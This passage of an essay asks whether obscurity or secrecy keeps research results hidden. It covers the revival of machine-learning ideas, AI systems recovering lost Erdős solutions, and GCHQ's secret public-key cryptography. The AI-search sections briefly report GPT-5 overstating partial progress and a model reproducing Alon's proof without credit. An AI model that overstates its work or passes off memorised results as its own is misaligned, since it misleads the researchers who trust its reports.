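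Neural-network researchers, however, did wait a long time for backpropagation. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff spent years in the 1960s trying to train a two-layer network, and Widrow later said they would have given their "eye teeth" for something like it. They used on-off neurons, as nearly everyone did, and backpropagation does not work with those. A clear paper on smooth neurons might have saved them a lot of time.

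### Diffusion models

A diffusion model makes an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at a time. To train one, a program takes a real image x₀ and mixes in random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

As the step number t rises from 1 to 1,000, ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. By the last step, the program has multiplied the original image by about 0.006, so almost nothing of it is left. A neural network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image and the step number. After training, it can start with pure noise and work back to a new image.

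Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, took the idea from the physics of how substances such as ink spread through water, and published it in 2015. Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* (2023) reports that his model was much too slow and its images looked worse than those from generative adversarial networks, the leading method of the time. Sohl-Dickstein doubted that anyone found it exciting then.

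In 2019 Yang Song, a doctoral student at Stanford, published a method that learned in which direction to change an image to make it more realistic. It worked best when he added noise to the training images and had the network remove it. Song had never heard of diffusion models, and learned of the connection when Sohl-Dickstein emailed him after the paper came out. *Tracing the Principles Behind Modern Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes the two approaches as one recipe with different prediction targets, so Song's work can fairly be called an independent rediscovery.

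*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) built openly on Sohl-Dickstein's original model and borrowed from Song's. Ho, Jain and Abbeel wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet shown that diffusion models could produce high-quality images. Jonathan Ho told Quanta Magazine that he needed great-looking samples to get the community's attention, which is again what Wentworth would expect.

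Ho and colleagues also tested which of their changes mattered. They scored images by Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, so lower scores are better.

| Method, tested on small colour photographs | Distance from real images |
|---|---|
| Song's 2019 model | 25.32 |
| Diffusion model that predicts noise, standard objective | 13.51 |
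| Same model, simplified objective | 3.17 |
| Best competing adversarial network without image labels | 3.26 |

The simplified objective was the standard formula without its weighting factors. Dropping them made training concentrate on the noisier images, where the network's task is harder. Ho and colleagues had made other changes, including using a more modern network, but dropping the weighting factors made the difference between mediocre images and the best then available.

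Poor results in early tests are a weak reason to consider an idea safe. Readers in 2015 could reasonably have concluded from the blurry output that the theory behind these models had little practical use. Even if the 2015 paper had stayed unread, Song's work would probably have led to similar models, though perhaps somewhat later.

### Fast weights and linear attention

Most networks keep the same weights after training. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber, then in Munich, described a network that rewrites the weights of a second network while it reads, so that those weights act as a short-term memory. Others had proposed rapidly changing "fast weights" since 1981. In a simple version, the program stores each new item by adding to a grid of numbers W:

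Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Here vₜ is the content to remember and kₜ is a key, or label, for finding it. To look something up, the program multiplies W by a query q. The result blends everything stored, giving the most weight to items whose keys best match q.

The transformer, the design behind most language models since 2017, also matches queries with keys. But it compares each new word with every earlier one, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 words and 50 million for 10,000. With a memory like W, each word takes the same work however long the text is. Researchers call this linear attention. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) describes the 1991 system as a transformer with linear attention, apart from a normalisation step.

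Other researchers arrived at linear attention around 2020 by simplifying the transformer. In 2021, Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber pointed out that it was mathematically equivalent to the older fast weights. They also proposed a better way to update the memory, which looks up what is already stored under a key and then adds only the correction. This method is a form of the "delta rule" that Widrow and Hoff had used to train single neurons.

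Linear attention became important in large language models in 2025. Two Chinese developers released models in which about three quarters of the attention layers use a descendant of this memory: Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear. That was 34 years after Schmidhuber's proposal and more than 60 after Widrow and Hoff's. Much of the delay came from the lack of a pressing need, because the computation required for long texts became a serious problem only once transformers were in wide use.

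The old method also came back mostly through rediscovery. Its author was one of the people who connected it with the new method, much as Sohl-Dickstein wrote to Song. An author who wanted an idea to stay obscure would have had to keep quiet at that point, but by then silence would no longer have contained it.

### Ideas that everyone knew and few people used

Many famous comebacks in machine learning are poor tests of obscurity because the idea was never obscure. Neural networks are the best example. *Between the Booms*, in Communications of the ACM, says computer scientists saw them as old and discredited in the late 1970s but as new and exciting in the mid-1990s. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had published an influential book on the limits of single-layer networks in 1969, and by the 1980s AI textbooks had dropped the subject. But research continued in engineering and psychology departments,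 where anyone curious could find it.

Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns across an image, have a similar history. Kunihiko Fukushima introduced the basic design in 1979 as the neocognitron, which alternated layers that detect patterns with layers that shrink the image. In 1989, Yann LeCun's team trained such networks with backpropagation to read handwritten digits. By 1996, commercial cheque-reading machines used the technology, but the approach remained marginal in computer vision.

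In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network that Hinton built with two students, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. It had eight layers and 60 million weights, and it ran on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games. The win came 33 years after the neocognitron, and banks had been using a descendant of that earlier network for about half of those years.

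Long short-term memory (LSTM) solved a problem in training networks that read a sequence one item at a time. The error signal passes backwards through every step, and each step multiplies it by some factor. After 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 leaves about one part in 38,000 of the signal, while a factor of 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times larger. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in a 1991 thesis supervised by Schmidhuber, and in 1997 the two published a design with a memory cell through which the signal can pass almost unchanged.

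According to Schmidhuber, his own students did much of the work that made LSTM practical. They added a "forget gate" around 2000, applied the network to speech in 2004 and won three handwriting competitions with it in 2009. Google adopted it for speech recognition in 2015 and for translation in 2016. The idea needed faster computers and more than a decade of engineering, but nobody had to rediscover it because its inventors never stopped working on it.

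People knew of these ideas but did not believe in them, which kept them out of use about as effectively as obscurity might have. But disbelief can end suddenly. Before 2010, many researchers thought that deep networks would not learn well unless each layer was first trained separately. In 2010, Dan Ciresan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's group set a record on a standard digit-recognition test with plain backpropagation and a GPU. Two years later, AlexNet's win changed opinion across the field.

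### Whether later authors had read the originals

Schmidhuber's history lists many other ideas that came back under new names. In 1969, Fukushima used rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. They became standard after 2010. In 1990, Stephen Hanson published a way to train networks with random disturbances, and according to Schmidhuber a version of it became popular decades later as "dropout". Schmidhuber also says he was first to propose distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate another, and he regards a pair of competing networks he proposed as the first generative adversarial network.

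He accuses later authors of failing to cite earlier ones, even in surveys written years afterwards, and writes about both unintentional and intentional plagiarism. He openly acknowledges that he has an interest in the outcome.

The dispute matters here because a missing citation can mean either independent rediscovery or uncredited use of the earlier paper. Schmidhuber's evidence is mostly dates and similarities, which usually don't show which one happened.

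Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) quotes Hinton's answer to Schmidhuber's criticism of a prize Hinton had won. Hinton said that Rumelhart had invented backpropagation independently, and that when they first published "we did not know the history". He claimed credit only for showing clearly that it could learn interesting internal representations. Rumelhart had said much the same in a 1995 interview, and conceded that they perhaps should have searched harder for precursors.

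Both men had a motive to say this, but the way Rumelhart found the method supports them. He pretended his neurons were linear, extended Widrow and Hoff's delta rule to several layers, and then put the smooth curves back. He recognised only at the end that he had been computing gradients. Someone who had read Werbos would have had no reason to take such an indirect route. Song's statement about diffusion is also believable because Sohl-Dickstein had to tell him about the connection.

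Much less is documented about rectified linear units and dropout. Schmidhuber offers no evidence about what the people who popularised them had read. Rectified linear units are so simple that finding Fukushima's paper would have saved little effort. The difficult part was learning that they helped in deep networks, which took experiments.

Hindsight can make old papers look more complete than they were. Schmidhuber counts the method of least squares, published in 1805, as the first neural network. *backstory of backpropagation* credits a 1962 book by the neural-network pioneer Frank Rosenblatt with inventing residual connections, which let information skip a layer. These became famous in 2015 in a network with more than 100 layers, and no one could have learned how to train such a network from a diagram of a residual connection in 1962. Counting such loose matches as returns makes returns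 seem more common and the delays before them longer.

### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by 1989, and Hooker dates the first of them, backpropagation, to 1963, but deep networks began to excel at recognising images only in 2011 and 2012.

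Training a neural network mostly involves multiplying big grids of numbers. An ordinary processor can run almost any program, but it has to move data to and from memory through a narrow channel that large networks quickly fill. A GPU performs many simple multiplications at once. Hooker compares a 2012 system that needed 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images with a 2013 system that did the same with two cores and four GPUs. Software mattered too, because until the mid-1990s AI researchers favoured the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules but were awkward for neural networks.

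Convolutional networks fit the argument best, though GPUs alone were not enough. Researchers had trained neural networks on GPUs since 2004, eight years before AlexNet, which also needed ImageNet's huge collection of labelled photographs. LSTM fits reasonably well. Schmidhuber writes that after a promising result with artificial languages in 2001, computing had to become 1,000 times cheaper before Google could use LSTM for translation.

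The evidence is mixed on whether slow, expensive computers held back backpropagation. Minsky said in 1991 that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive for it. But Werbos used it in the early 1970s because the standard method for his forecasting problem ran too slowly. Computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, which must have helped. But cheaper computing does not explain why Werbos's committee called the method first doubtful and then trivial, or why Widrow and Hoff stayed with on-off neurons.

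Diffusion is the clearest counterexample to the view that old ideas return because hardware improves. GPUs were already standard when diffusion models were introduced in 2015. Ho and colleagues later trained two versions of their noise-predicting model on the same hardware, and changing only the training objective improved the FID score on CIFAR-10 from 13.51 to 3.17 (lower is better).

Linear attention keeps a memory that changes with every word. Training it therefore seems to require processing the words one by one, which would leave most of a GPU idle, whereas a transformer can process a whole training text at once. The delta-rule version of linear attention became practical for large models after researchers worked out in 2024 how to reorganise its training to suit GPUs.

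Ideas that have not yet succeeded are harder to judge. Hooker mentions capsule networks, a 2017 design for computer vision that runs acceptably on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs. Nobody knows whether it would have succeeded on different chips, and Hooker concedes that such questions are difficult to answer. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion, which applies the noise-removing approach to language, might be better in the long run but lacks efficient hardware. That same year, Inception Labs released Mercury, a commercial text diffusion model that was very fast on standard Nvidia GPUs, so guesses about which ideas lack suitable hardware can go out of date within months.

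Where hardware really is the obstacle, it delays the use of famous and obscure ideas alike, and the length of the delay is partly predictable. Schmidhuber estimates that computing has become ten times cheaper every five years since 1941. At that rate, an idea that is 1,000 times too expensive today would become affordable in 15 years, or in five for a developer willing to spend 100 times as much.

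### How long neglect lasted, and what ended it

The dates in the table are approximate, and those in the first column depend on what counts as the same idea. For instance, using Hooker's date for backpropagation would add seven years to its delay.

| Idea | First described | Came into wide use | Delay in years | Attention in between | What was missing | How it returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
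| Rectified linear units | 1969 | 2010–11 | about 41 | Unclear | Evidence that they help deep networks | Unclear |
| Backpropagation | 1970 | 1986 | 16 | Obscure | Smooth neurons, a demonstration, cheaper computing | Independent rediscovery |
| Convolutional networks | 1979 | 2012 | 33 | Well known, out of fashion | GPUs and labelled images | Continuous development |
| Dropout | 1990 | 2012 | 22 | Unclear | Evidence that it helps large networks | Unclear |
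| Fast weights | 1991 | 2025 | 34 | Little known | A need for cheap long texts, training that suits GPUs | Rediscovery, then a link to the original |
| LSTM | 1997 | 2009–15 | 12–18 | Known, little used | Cheaper computing and years of engineering | Continuous development |
| Diffusion models | 2015 | 2020 | 5 | Little interest | A better training objective and network | Rediscovery, then revival |

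Only backpropagation, fast weights and diffusion models provide much evidence about whether obscurity can contain an idea. Researchers reinvented all three, and only one had a reader of the original work who did much to bring it into wide use. Fast weights provide the weakest evidence of the three because Schmidhuber kept publishing on them.

The typical delay of around 20 years reflects a period when computers were far slower and the field was tiny, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. The five-year delay for diffusion may be closer to what an author should expect now. It does not prove that delays are getting shorter, because an idea from 2015 that takes 30 years to return cannot be in the table yet.

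In the five cases with a clear history, people usually lacked a reason to believe that the idea would work. They got one from an experiment, often after computers had become fast enough to run it. A better way to search the literature was not the missing component in any of these cases. It would have helped Rumelhart, but he managed without it.

### The missing denominator

All seven ideas are in the table because they succeeded. Bau Lab describes its reading list, which covers several of them, as the greatest hits among thousands of papers on deep learning. Such lists leave out the ideas that never returned, so they cannot show how often ignored ideas return.

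The closest existing figures are van Raan's rate for engineering and computer science and Dey and colleagues' rate for machine learning. Neither would capture most of this history. Van Raan's search covered papers from 1980 to 1994, which leaves out the original work on backpropagation, rectified linear units, LSTM and diffusion. Diffusion also returned too quickly to count as a ten-year sleep. Above all, Linnainmaa's thesis would have looked like a failure by citation counts in 1990, even though laboratories around the world were using backpropagation by then.

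A better study could start with a random sample of little-cited papers from a 1990s machine-learning conference such as NeurIPS, which published roughly 1,500 papers that decade. Researchers would first write a short description of each paper's main idea without looking at any later work. Other researchers would then search for the same idea in modern methods and ask the people who introduced those methods what they had read. They would classify each idea as never returned, revived, independently rediscovered, or used without credit.

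The study would need a safeguard against searchers counting loose resemblances as matches. The organisers could mix in descriptions of made-up ideas that sound plausible but appear in no paper. If the searchers found modern versions of 5% of the made-up ideas and 6% of the real ones, most of the apparent returns would be coincidence. A second sample of well-cited papers from the same years would show how much difference early attention makes.

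Even a sample of 300 papers could be informative. If none had returned, the true rate would probably be below 1%. That result would not distinguish a rate of 1% from van Raan's rate of about 3 in 10,000, at which all the conference's papers from the decade would yield less than one case. But if rediscovery is as common as the histories of backpropagation and diffusion suggest, the sample might contain several returns that citation counts have not recorded.

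## AI systems that find or rederive old results

Van Raan's main search for sleeping beauties used citations up to 2013, when people did nearly all the reading, so his rates describe how often someone who could use a neglected paper happened to find it. A researcher has time for a small part of the literature, reads one or two languages, and finds older work by following references or guessing the right search term. An AI system with a search tool can go through far more papers, translate them and recognise an idea under an unfamiliar name. David Rumelhart missed a Finnish thesis on rounding errors that never mentioned neural networks, but such a system might have found it in an afternoon.

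Better search can shorten the time between a paper becoming useful and someone noticing, so past revival rates probably understate the chance that a paper published today will be revived. But it removes only some causes of neglect. It would not have made a 1993 paper on quantum random walks useful before anyone had a quantum computer to run them on.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

Searching the literature for knowledge that nobody has put together predates language models. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. People with Raynaud's syndrome lose circulation in their fingers and toes in the cold. One group of medical papers reported that these patients tend to have thick blood, platelets that clump easily and blood vessels that narrow too readily. A separate group reported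 that fish oil improves all three. Hardly anyone cited both groups, so nobody had suggested in print that fish oil might help.

Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, and a small controlled trial in 1989 found that it helped patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease. He reasoned that if A affects B, and B affects C, then A may affect C, even if no author has read about both A and C. He and Neil Smalheiser later wrote a program, Arrowsmith, that listed the terms that two sets of article titles shared. A person then judged which of those terms might usefully link A to C.

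The hard part was judging which pairs of papers had a useful connection. A million papers form about 500 billion pairs, and most pairs that share a technical term have no such connection. Arrowsmith could match words but could not assess whether a connection made sense, and language models have changed that.

### Lost solutions to Erdős problems

The best evidence on what AI search can find comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, published more than 1,500 papers and posed many unsolved problems in them. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting these problems on a website that labels each one open or solved. "Open" roughly means that at least one mathematician looked online for a solution and didn't find one. A problem wrongly labeled open has a published solution that specialists wanted but couldn't find, so the site is a good test of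 how well obscurity hides results.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke ran the test with OpenAI's GPT-5. For each problem labelled open, they gave the model a link or screenshot and told it to search the internet for a solution despite the label. It found published solutions to 10 problems and substantial partial progress on 10 more. The site still listed 685 problems as open at the end of October 2025. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references, though the model sometimes overstated partial progress.

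People had missed these solutions for ordinary reasons. The first success, on problem #339, came from a single query. Erdős and a co-author had posed the problem in a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, far too many for a person to check for one answer. A 1984 paper settled #515 by proving a more general result in different vocabulary, without mentioning Erdős or the problem. The answer to #1043 was a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper. Most of the work behind it was in an earlier German paper, which GPT-5 translated and explained.

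In one case GPT-5 also supplied a missing step, which a conventional search engine could not have done. A 1982 paper had proved a result about splitting part of a network into two groups with no links inside either, and GPT-5 used the larger group to get partial progress on problem #750.

Google DeepMind followed in December 2025 with Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini model. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia attempted all 700 problems then labelled open, and that its own checker passed 212 answers. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of these, judging 137 wrong, 50 correct only under a reading that Erdős had not intended, and 13 correct under the intended reading.

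The literature already contained solutions to nine of the 13 problems. Aletheia had found five of these solutions by searching. It worked out the other four itself, and people found the earlier versions afterwards. The answers to the remaining four problems seemed new, but that number had fallen from nine as experts found more old papers. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open because of obscurity, not difficulty. A 1981 paper, whose authors apparently didn't know that #1089 was an Erdős problem, had answered it in an offhand remark.

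Nine out of 700 is not the search's success rate, because nobody knows how many of the 700 had a published solution. Sawhney and Sellke had also removed some of the easier cases two months earlier. The possibility that the four "new" solutions are in print somewhere can't be ruled out either.

The number of cases has grown since. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, started a public register of AI contributions to the problems. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, count AI-assisted literature searches on 77 problems in the register as of 30 June 2026. Some of these searches found only part of an answer or nothing. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* credits AI tools with helping to get about 100 problems marked as solved, mostly through literature search.

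Few of the recovered results were important. Bloom, writing with Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI, says that many of the problems AI solved were ones mathematicians had forgotten until the website made them popular (Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*). Authors who rely on obscurity also expect nobody to think their paper important, so the unimportance of the recovered results should not reassure them much.

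### A result the models missed

A Sidon set is a set of whole numbers in which no two pairs have the same difference. Erdős conjectured that any finite Sidon set can be extended to a perfect difference set, whose differences, taken modulo some whole number, include every nonzero value exactly once. He offered $1,000 for an answer and repeated the question in at least 16 papers between 1976 and 1997.

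Alexeev and Mixon (2025), in *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof*, showed that the set {1, 2, 4, 8, 13} cannot be extended to a perfect difference set. While writing up the proof, they discovered that Marshall Hall had published a different counterexample in 1947, almost three decades before Erdős first posed the problem. Hall's paper appeared in a famous journal, and a standard book of unsolved problems cites it two sentences before stating the conjecture.

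Alexeev and Mixon had searched the literature reasonably thoroughly before they began, but they did not find Hall's result. No language model could find it either, even when Alexeev and Mixon insisted that it existed. They came across Hall's paper by accident while looking for support for another conjecture.

Lack of access is one plausible explanation. Hall gave the counterexample in passing after a theorem, so a model that could see only the title and abstract, perhaps because of a paywall, would have found nothing related to the question. Even so, an author who deliberately put a hazardous result in an aside in a subscription journal might not keep it hidden. The solutions to #1043 and #1089 were also asides in old papers, and AI systems found one and led people to the other. Hall's result was itself found when somebody looked at his paper for another reason.

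A model can miss a paper because its user asked for something else. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that GPT-5.2 had solved Erdős problem #333. He and a friend had been asking the model for proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that within hours another user of the Erdős Problems website pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. Aletheia had found the 1977 solution earlier that month.

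People are also still useful searchers. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a forum member, KoishiChan, who had repeatedly found earlier solutions to problems that AI was thought to have solved first. An author therefore has to consider that people and AI systems can search together, and that each will find some of what the other misses.

### Questions that nobody has asked

All these searches began with a precise question. Bloom had spent years collecting Erdős's problems and working out what the vaguer ones meant, so anyone could paste a statement into a chatbot and check whether a paper answered it. There is no such list for finding a dormant paper on how neural networks learn, and someone who could use the paper may not have recognized the problem it solves.

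AI search is most useful to the readers Steven Byrnes worried about, pioneers who already know what they need. They can describe the missing component in plain language and have a model look for it under any name and in any field. A developer with no particular question would instead need a model to read everything and flag whatever might matter.

False alarms make this harder. Suppose that 300 of a million ignored papers contain something useful to an AI developer, and that a model flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 270 useful papers and about 10,000 useless ones, so roughly one in 38 flagged papers would be useful. Mathematicians can often check a proof by reading it or having a computer verify it, but testing a training method takes an experiment, and Wentworth expected most theory to take months to apply.

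That cost may not protect an author for long. If agents could run a meaningful first test of each flagged paper for $1,000, testing the whole list would cost about $10 million, which a large developer might gladly pay for 270 useful ideas. These figures are invented, but they illustrate that protection from undirected search depends more on the price of testing ideas than on how many people have read them.

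Even in mathematics, checking was slow. Feng and colleagues found that the most laborious step was checking whether the surviving solutions were already in the literature and whether they answered the intended question.

### Working the result out again

An AI system that can rederive a result doesn't need to find the paper. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI tested this with a recent theorem about gradient descent, the procedure used to train neural networks by repeatedly taking a small step downhill. The theorem concerns how large the steps can be while ensuring that no step brings a larger improvement than the one before. The first version of the paper guaranteed this for certain smooth functions with steps up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply the slope can change. A later version raised the limit to 1.75/L, the best possible.

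Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked it to improve the result. It proved the guarantee for steps up to 1.5/L in under 18 minutes, using a different argument from the one in the later version. He estimated that most experts would have needed a few days. OpenAI's internal models, which could work for hours, reached 1.75/L from the question alone.

A model may need a hint to rederive a result. In the same collection, the physicist Alex Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole, a result the model had no access to. It wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. After Lupsasca had it solve the simpler case of flat space, it got the black-hole case right in 18 minutes. Someone who knows roughly where to look for an answer can therefore get more from a model than someone who doesn't.

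These are single cases that experts chose to report. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, ran a more systematic test on mathematical problems first solved in 2026. Seven models attempted 40 of them, with up to three hours for each. To succeed, a model had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The test had three conditions: no outside material, search limited to material from before the solutions appeared, and access to the live web.

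| Model | No search | Older material only | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 | 5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 24 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The table shows how many of the 40 problems each model solved when the test software kept prompting it to continue. Without those prompts, several models gave up within minutes. Across all runs, prompted or not, 167 of the 181 successes on the live web came after the model had fetched a published solution. In a typical case, no model solved Erdős problem #152 in 28 attempts without the live web, but 11 of 14 attempts succeeded once models could reach the problem's page or forum thread, which linked to a proof.

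These models found solutions much more easily than they rederived them, so a publicly available paper gave them a solution they mostly could not produce in three hours. The live-web scores probably overstate how well they would find a dormant paper, because many of these solutions were recent and some were one link away from the question. Even so, the best model failed on 13 of the 40.

AI systems can rederive more than the low scores without search suggest. Published material credits an AI system with the key mathematics for 55 of the 110 solved problems in the full benchmark. Other systems, or the same ones with more time, had evidently worked out many of these answers from scratch.

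These results concern theorems, which a computer can check. Rederiving a training method may be harder, because a model would have to run experiments to find out whether each attempt worked.

### Remembering without knowing the source

A model can also reproduce a paper from its training data without searching for it. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty attempts, it gave an elegant proof of half of the exact answer, and they found the other half themselves. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the whole answer almost three years earlier. GPT-5 had given the same proof as Alon without mentioning him. GPT-5 Pro found his paper in response to a new query.

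Guruswami and Gopalan think the model reproduced Alon's proof without recognising where it came from. Feng and colleagues call this risk "subconscious plagiarism". They checked Aletheia's reasoning logs for the four solutions it seemed to have rederived and found no sign of copying, but could not rule out that it had learned the solutions during training. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one of the four, #397, was a problem from a 2012 Chinese contest, so a model might well have seen the solution in training.

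An AI model could give an engineer an idea from a dormant paper without the engineer knowing that the paper exists. The engineer would not cite it, so the paper would still look forgotten. Unlike a company that deliberately hides its source, the engineer could not reveal it even if asked. This also makes it harder to distinguish revival from independent rediscovery. Asking people what they had read helped to settle the history of backpropagation, but it won't establish what a model absorbed.

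A model that can reproduce one short proof may still be unable to recall every paper it was trained on. A famous result may appear in the training data thousands of times and a neglected paper only once. Obscurity probably does more to prevent a model from recalling a paper than from finding it through search.

### More papers, and a preference for famous ones

The growth of the literature helps the author. Submissions to arXiv have grown strongly over the years, and Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people were posting many more AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages, which no human had read or would read.

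If people spend no more time reading, doubling the number of papers halves the average attention each one gets. This matters less for old papers that already have no readers than for new work that might have found a few early ones, who seem to make a later awakening more likely. Software is less affected because it can read more as spending on computers grows, but a search tool that returns only ten papers may now return ten near-duplicates of something else. The additional papers could also make old ideas less obscure if some of them restate those ideas or cite the originals.

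Language models also tend to suggest work that is already famous. Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, removed the references from recent machine-learning papers and prompted models to suggest the missing ones. The suggestions resembled the original references but favoured highly cited papers more strongly, even after controlling for factors such as publication year. Someone who asks a model for the main work on a subject will probably get the same papers as everyone else.

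The models in that study answered from memory. The systems that recovered lost Erdős solutions searched the web for the answer to an exact question and found it even in little-known papers. The bias should therefore make an obscure paper harder to find for practitioners who want a general overview, but they were unlikely to read it anyway. It should do much less to hide the paper from a specialist who can describe the missing result.

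## Withholding results and independent rediscovery

Search software cannot find an unreleased paper, so withholding a result prevents its revival, whereas obscurity only makes revival less likely. Other people can still work the result out independently. British government cryptographers kept public-key cryptography secret for 27 years, but outsiders invented it within about seven. Secrecy has the biggest advantage over obscurity when a result is hard to rediscover and few people need to know it.

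### How often people make the same discovery

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at roughly the same time, including calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection. In most cases, the independent inventions came within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. The sociologist Robert Merton had found about 260 cases by 1961. He also noticed that people had repeatedly and independently discovered the idea of multiple discovery itself since the early 19th century, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily.

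These lists leave out discoveries that only one person made, so they don't directly give a rate. A simple model can estimate what is missing. Suppose many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a discovery, so that the number who succeed follows a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The chance that exactly k people succeed is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

The ratio of triple discoveries to double ones is then μ/3. Merton's collection had 179 doubles and 51 triples, a ratio of 0.285, so μ is about 0.85. If one discoverer had kept quiet, the chance that at least one other person would have succeeded is 1 − e^(−0.85), or about 57%. This estimate applies at best to major discoveries, because those are the ones historians list. The psychologist Dean Simonton fitted models of this kind to the lists in the late 1970s.

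Studies of ordinary research find much lower rates. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure them. In one of the best designs, the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the Protein Data Bank, where biologists deposit the structures of proteins. A team usually deposits a structure before its paper comes out, and the entry stays hidden for a while. This let Hill and Stein identify teams that had finished the same structure without seeing each other's work. About 3% of projects were scooped in this way.

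In a survey that Warren Hagstrom published in 1974, about three in five American scientists said someone had beaten them to a result at least once. That is consistent with a low risk per project. A scientist who completes 30 projects, with a 3% chance of being beaten on each, has a 60% chance of being beaten at least once.

Both studies count only rivals who finished first or at about the same time. If a team had withheld a protein structure in 2005, another team might have solved it in 2009, and neither method would count the later solution. 3% is therefore too low an estimate for a result that has to stay hidden for decades.

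The rediscovery of Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity is the most famous case, but it may not have been fully independent. In 1900 three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, published similar results from plant crosses within a few months. All three had read Mendel's paper by the time they published their main accounts, and historians still disagree about how much each had understood beforehand. De Vries left Mendel out of his first short report and credited him in a longer one. Still, several people were doing the right experiments by then. If Mendel had withheld his paper, the laws would probably have appeared only slightly later than they did, so secrecy would have added little to the 35-year delay that obscurity caused.

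### What secrecy bought at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In January 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, argued in an internal report that this was unnecessary. He got the idea from a wartime Bell Telephone report by an author he couldn't identify. It described a phone system in which the listener added noise to the line and then subtracted it, so the speaker needed no secret. Steven Byrnes worried about readers like Ellis, who had a specific problem and found help in an obscure document.

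Ellis had no practical method. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, found one in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes only the product, n. To send a number m, someone raises it to the power n, divides by n and sends the remainder. With the primes 3 and 11, n is 33, and the message 2 becomes 8, the remainder when 2³³ is divided by 33. The recipient, who knows the primes, can calculate that the exponent 17 reverses this, since dividing 8¹⁷ by 33 leaves a remainder of 2. An eavesdropper would have to factor n, which is easy for 33 but impractical for a number with hundreds of digits.

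In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, a colleague, found a related way for two people to agree on a key over an open line. GCHQ published none of this until December 1997.

| Discovery | At GCHQ | In public | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages need no shared secret | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | Almost 7 years |
| Encryption based on factoring | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | 3–4 years |
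| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | 2–3 years |

Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had also proposed a cruder scheme in 1974 for a course project. Outsiders took less time to match the practical methods than to match the original idea, perhaps because computer networks were giving more people a reason to work on the problem.

For the last 20 years of the secret, GCHQ was hiding only that it had discovered the idea first. It also made little use of its lead, because the calculations were slow on the computers of the time. In 1982, Ellis reportedly told Whitfield Diffie that researchers outside GCHQ had done much more with the idea than GCHQ had. Still, delaying dangerous AI by a few years could be valuable, particularly if safety researchers used the time well.

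This is only one case, and it may make secrecy look less effective than it is. If GCHQ made other discoveries that no outsider has matched, people outside the agency can't count them until it releases them.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

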